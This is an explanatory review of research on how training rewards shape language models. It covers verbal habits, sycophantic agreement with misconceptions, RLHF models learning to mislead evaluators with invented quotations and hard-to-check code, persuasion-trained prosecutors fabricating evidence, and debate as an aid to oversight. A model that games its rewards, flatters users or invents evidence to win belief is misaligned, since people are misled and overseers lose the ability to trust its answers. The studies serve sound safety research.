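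OpenAI applied that reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions as in answers with them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the habit more common, some of the model's answers become examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model starts out with more of the habit. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had spread as well.

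Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned two small open models to mention goblins under one of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, and then tried each model under the others. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some more unusual prompts appeared mostly under those prompts. They repeated this with three other behaviors, for 120 fine-tuned models in all. The more a prompt's effect on the model's internal activity differed from the default, the less the behavior spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

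Habits learned under other prompts also spread further when the model had first been trained under the default prompt. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so it may be hard to confine a reward's effects to the personality it was meant for. But Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit with example answers rather than a reward, so their experiment is evidence only about how a habit spreads once learned.

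Companies have acknowledged other verbal habits without tracing them to a reward. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews what eight developers had published by October 2026. Anthropic had responded to complaints about jargon and opaque phrasing in its models, and OpenAI to complaints about stock terms and awkward wording. According to the review, these statements give goals and improved examples but don't explain the cause. The goblin report is still the most detailed public account of a laboratory tracing a verbal habit to its own reward.

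### From small models to commercial ones

The controlled experiments used models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters and a single source of reward. Commercial chatbots are probably much larger, and their developers combine many reward signals, some of which may cancel a bias that another creates. OpenAI's main reward signal apparently kept flattery in check until the update weakened that signal. Experiments on small models also can't show whether a larger policy would find subtler ways to raise its score or improve its content enough to have less to gain from formatting.

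The design of the reward can determine whether training makes a model more or less repetitive. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories. When the model was rewarded for meeting a written list of criteria, its score on a measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6. When the training used comparisons between stories and a planned sequence of tasks, the score fell to 7.5. Models that trained directly on their own grades also inserted stray symbols into the middle of sentences. The size of an effect under one reward is therefore a poor guide to its size under another, even in the same small model.

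Companies could test their own models by repeating a training run with one reward signal removed. After OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward signal, it removed that signal, but it also filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it made both changes, the disappearance of goblins from later models wouldn't show how much of the habit came from the reward itself and how much came from examples the reward had left in the data.

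## Does training for approval favor persuasion over truth?

Training favors persuasion over truth only when it leads people to approve of a model's answers, or believe its claims, more often without making the answers more accurate. A chatbot can learn to use more bold type or give firmer verdicts without misleading anyone.

### How approval can rise without accuracy

Suppose people look at a model's answers and accept or reject each one. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that people accept, and f the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

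approval = c·t + (1 − c)·f

people's error rate = c·(1 − t) + (1 − c)·f.

Approval can rise because the model gets more answers right or because clearer explanations help people recognize the right ones. Developers want both. But approval also rises if people accept more wrong answers, and an approval rating can't show which of these happened.

A reader can prefer the version of an answer with a list or a "not X but Y" contrast and still believe the same claims, so a higher score for these structures doesn't show that they persuade. Most of the experiments on them had people or models choose between two answers, without asking which claims they believed. Length and assertiveness do affect belief, since readers trust long explanations more than short ones and miss more errors in assertive text.

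Discussions of this subject often run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- Reward models favor forms that make people believe an answer.
- Ordinary training on human approval makes a model's errors harder to spot.
- Rewarding a model for changing people's beliefs makes it say more false things.

The experiments with edited pairs give good evidence for the first claim when it comes to confident wording, since several reward models penalized hedges and one also rewarded invented details. The evidence is mixed for length and almost absent for lists and contrasts.

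### Wrong answers that passed inspection

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) was the first paper to directly test whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot. It used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question from the QuALITY dataset about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

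The researchers used PPO to train policies with about 7 billion parameters each. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people who checked programs wrote only 2.4 simple tests each on average. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

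The researchers then hired people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The 35 reading evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten programming evaluators, all students who knew Python, had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

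| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the reward model trained on verdicts about arguments, evaluators did worse than chance.

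If c did not change, the two equations above imply that wrong answers contributed half the sum of the change in approval and the change in the error rate. In programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or practically the whole rise in approval. With the Chatbot Arena reward, wrong answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the other reading reward, wrong answers added 10.8 points and correct answers subtracted 4.8, so the evaluators must have rejected more correct answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

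Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

The reading model's arguments were harder to fault after training. It had sometimes begun by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, but now its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented was more believable. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

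In programming, the trained model's incorrect programs used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. This change in form made errors harder to find by reading the code, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt. The unreadable code was a side effect of rewarding programs for passing two easy tests.

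As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that those rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. On the reading questions, however, the comparison makes the control look slightly better than it was. The control rewarded only the right choice, not the argument for it, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often chose "I'm not sure", which the researchers counted as rejecting the answer.

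### What the reward model could not see

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* after inspecting the original study's code. They argue that its reading experiments made it nearly impossible for the models to learn anything other than misleading people, though they don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

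The right answer depends on the passage, but neither reward model received the passage when scoring the policy's arguments, so the score could depend only on how convincing the argument sounded. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. GPT-4o classified 86–89% of the questions as requiring information missing from that excerpt.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. A policy that always answers "B" is right about half the time whatever argument it writes, so training can improve only the argument.

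They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version, giving both models the complete passage. They also switched to a newer policy, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the shortened passages back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, as it had in their rerun of the original code. The missing text explains much of the failure to learn, but the older model or the older prompts must also have contributed to the original result.

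Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They counted a run as a failure if the reward rose and accuracy fell, which is a narrower test than the one used here. People may accept more wrong answers even when the reward rises and accuracy stays flat, and only human evaluators could have shown whether they did.

The programming experiment had milder versions of the same problem. About a third of the problem descriptions reached the policy incomplete, and the 384-token limit on its programs may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model on this task.

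Wen and colleagues replied to the critique on LessWrong, a discussion site. They said they had deliberately hidden the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. They had not instructed, trained or rewarded the policy to deceive people, and they pointed out that common training software also cuts long inputs. They accepted that people could disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception.

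The reply is partly convincing, because raters often do judge text they can't check. But the evaluators in this study had the passage and three minutes to search it, so a reward model without the passage has much less information than the people it stands in for. A rater's lack of time also doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer the question. The original paper called its pipeline standard and contrasted it with earlier work that had used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked", so readers would not have guessed that the policy was missing most of the text.

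The human measurements are still valid. When the reward can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones and the policy can't produce correct ones, training can lead to wrong answers that people believe and the reward model scores highly. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because text that exploits a reward model often looks bad to people.

The programming result is stronger. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, the reward had some connection to correctness, and evaluators were better calibrated with the control, which presumably had the same length limits. But the reward came from a rule about two tests rather than a reward model, so the result shows the danger of weak checks in general and can't show the effect of reward models' preferences in wording.

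### Well-written agreement with a mistake

A reward model that prefers an eloquent falsehood to a correction could push a policy toward falsehood even in a well-run pipeline. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. They then used the reward model to compare a reply that convincingly agreed with the user against corrections with and without an explanation of why the user was wrong.

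The reward model scored the agreeing reply higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Much of that is probably a preference for explained answers, because the model usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing reply. On the hardest misconceptions, though, it scored the agreeing reply higher than the explained correction 45% of the time.

The comparison was deliberately unequal. The researchers generated 4,096 agreeing replies to each misconception and used another reward model to pick the best, but they didn't select the corrections this way. The result shows how a reward model scores heavily optimized falsehoods, but not how often ordinary drafts would mislead it.

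Crowd workers without internet access chose between replies that agreed with a misconception and replies that corrected it and explained why. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing replies did not flatter them. When they chose an agreeing reply, they probably found its argument more convincing.

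Choosing replies by their reward model score still reduced agreement with users' misconceptions on average. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to agree with the user, had it write 4,096 replies, and selected the one with the highest score. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies still agreed with the user, compared with about 25% when an ideal judge that always prefers the truth made the selection. Results improved somewhat further when the conversation scored by the reward model included a request for truthful answers.

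Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier stages must have contributed.

To test whether models learn sycophancy from human raters, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

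Agreement is often the right response, so counting how often raters reward it doesn't separate agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in *From Preference Data to Personalization* with a grader that first assessed whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, in the same Anthropic data (HH-RLHF) and two other datasets.

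| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, and because it is a correlation, the effect of agreement itself may be smaller. But a weak preference in the data isn't necessarily harmless after training. In the ideal calculation at β = 0.1, a 60% preference raised a feature's frequency from 10% of answers to 87%.

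The preference for agreeable answers varied with the type of claim and the dataset, and this variation matters more than the preference's average size. For valid factual claims, raters in all three datasets favored the more agreeable answer. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, they chose the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's voters were real users judging answers to their own questions, and they rewarded agreement most strongly on these invalid claims.

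An LLM judge's instructions can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained versions of a small Llama model, some with grading instructions that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, and others with instructions that played those values down. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained to emphasize these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the others. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

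Ordinary training plausibly makes errors harder to spot, but the evidence is only suggestive. In the one study where people checked answers before and after training, the reading models had almost no chance of learning the truth. The reward model for Claude 2 usually favored a well-explained correction. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew shows that approval can mislead a developer, but the complaint was about flattery, and nobody measured how many errors users missed.

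### A courtroom game that rewards belief

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for changing a listener's mind instead of for winning approval. They used 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. The model plays the prosecutor, and another language model plays a juror. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers can identify invented facts more reliably than in an open-ended argument.

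The prosecutor sends three messages, and after each one the juror states a probability of voting to convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward is

μ₃ − μ₀,

where μ₀ is the juror's probability at the start and μ₃ is the probability after the third message. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the evidence supports a conviction.

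After 100 training steps, the stubborn juror's average shift had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 with a 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The largest possible shift is 0.9, so the trained prosecutors came close to certain conviction. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. For example, in the case of Francis Smith, who killed a man in Hammersmith in 1804 during a ghost scare, a prosecutor claimed that no one had reported seeing a phantom that night, although this was not in the evidence.

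The policy also invented more in two games it had not trained on, one about selling a house and one about giving nutrition advice. Training against listeners who are harder to persuade seems to make the problem worse. Invented evidence appeared in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one.

Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games to see which tactics were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, controlling for differences between cases, prompts and models. Misrepresenting the evidence, pressing the juror to change its belief and inventing facts had some of the strongest associations, but logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, so training could favor whichever worked and was easy to find.

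Some of the inventions may have been mistakes that the policy could not detect. When Wei and colleagues asked successive versions of the policy whether the same invented claims were true, later versions accepted more of them. Teaching the policy to recognize fabrications made it almost perfect at that test but barely changed how often it used dishonest or coercive tactics.

Penalizing those tactics worked better, but the juror's shift grew much less than without the penalty. Deducting 0.3 for each tactic cut their number by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger, and the shift grew by only about a quarter over its starting level. When the policy first learned from honest arguments by a stronger model, the number of tactics fell by 72% and 61%, and the shift grew by 31% and 49%.

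These results may not fully apply to people because the juror was a language model. The same model also audited the prosecutor's arguments for misconduct. The trained policies used lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which would sound strange to a human juror and may have exploited a quirk of the model. A person might also become suspicious of a prosecutor who kept producing new facts.

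### Political conversations with people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested rewards for persuasion on human listeners. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to move them toward a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims. Its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

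"The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" describes a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction, which is best-of-n sampling with persuasion as the reward. With two Llama models, this method increased the average persuasive effect by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Commercial models gained less, 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their drafts differed less from one another.

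Accuracy does fall, but far less than in the courtroom. One likely reason is that choosing among 12 drafts only selects from what the model already writes, while 100 steps of training can change its writing.

Training on persuasive examples had a different effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models on successful persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 percentage points and persuasiveness did not clearly change.

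The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than a simple instruction to be persuasive. But it also reduced accuracy. Under that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. That is at least nine inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two.

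Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all their conditions, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive once the total number of claims was held constant. More likely, people respond to a lot of specific information, and a model that has to supply that much runs out of true claims. Participants who could not check each claim would have had trouble noticing the false ones.

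A preference for detail resembles a form bias in that a listener can notice how detailed an answer is without knowing the subject, just as they can notice its length or confident tone. But unlike bold type, each added detail is a new claim that the model could get wrong.

A comparison of two versions of GPT-4o is also relevant to ordinary training. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training, because the two versions appear to be the same size. Nobody outside the company knows which part of that training was responsible. Both versions also had instructions to persuade, so the comparison is weak evidence about everyday answers.

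Of the three claims, the best supported is that rewarding belief change leads to more falsehood. A controlled training experiment and a very large study of people both support it, although the effect ranges from a couple of percentage points to a sixfold increase in invented claims. It would be a mistake to apply these numbers to chatbots trained on ordinary preferences, because a rater who prefers an answer hasn't necessarily changed their mind and can penalize a false claim they notice.

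### When an opponent can answer back

Persuasive arguments can help judges find the truth when models argue opposite sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to reading questions from QuALITY, before judges who could not see the passage. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% without any arguments. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made both debaters more persuasive, for example by having them draft several arguments and keeping the most convincing one.

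The logistic formula behind reward models helps explain how this is possible. Suppose a judge chooses the true side with probability σ(s_T − s_F), where s_T and s_F are the persuasive strengths of the true and false sides. If optimization adds a to the true side's strength and b to the false side's, accuracy rises whenever a is larger than b. With a starting gap of 0.5, the judge is right 62% of the time. If the true side gains 2 and the false side gains 1, accuracy rises to 82%. The true side may well gain more, because it can quote real evidence and point out what its opponent has invented. When a single model argues for a wrong answer, only the false side gains, so accuracy falls.

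Wen and colleagues used the same collection of passages and got the opposite result, so the differences in design are informative. Their evaluators saw one argument and no rebuttal. They had the passage, but three minutes is little time to search 5,000 tokens for a misquotation. Khan and colleagues' judges had no passage, but a tool marked which quotations matched the text exactly, and the opposing debater had a reason to find the sentence that mattered. Evidence seems to help a judge most when someone points to the relevant part and the judge can confirm that it's real.

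Ordinary preference training is more like the single argument. A rater may see two answers side by side, but neither answer responds to the other, and both may contain the same mistake. Most reward models score an answer without retrieving any outside information.

Later experiments support debate, but with more reservations. Several compare it with "consultancy", in which one model argues for one answer and the judge hears no reply. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that all five types of judge it tested were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by up to 19 percentage points. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found an advantage for debate in three of five model pairings and no difference in the other two.

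In the same 2026 experiments, debate helped mostly by getting the judge to reject more wrong answers. In three of the pairings, it cut the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed (f) by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers the judge endorsed (t) stayed about the same. This is the reverse of what happened to Wen and colleagues' evaluators. Consultancy made the judge agree more with whatever answer it heard. But debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarizing them.

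AI judges don't always use a debate well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from 84% to 77% after consultancy and from 85% to 79% after debate, though the drop after debate could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debate. Three other commercial models showed no clear change, and debate did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the open models. Adding an opponent to training would therefore help only if the judge that assigns the reward can recognize which side has exposed a real error.
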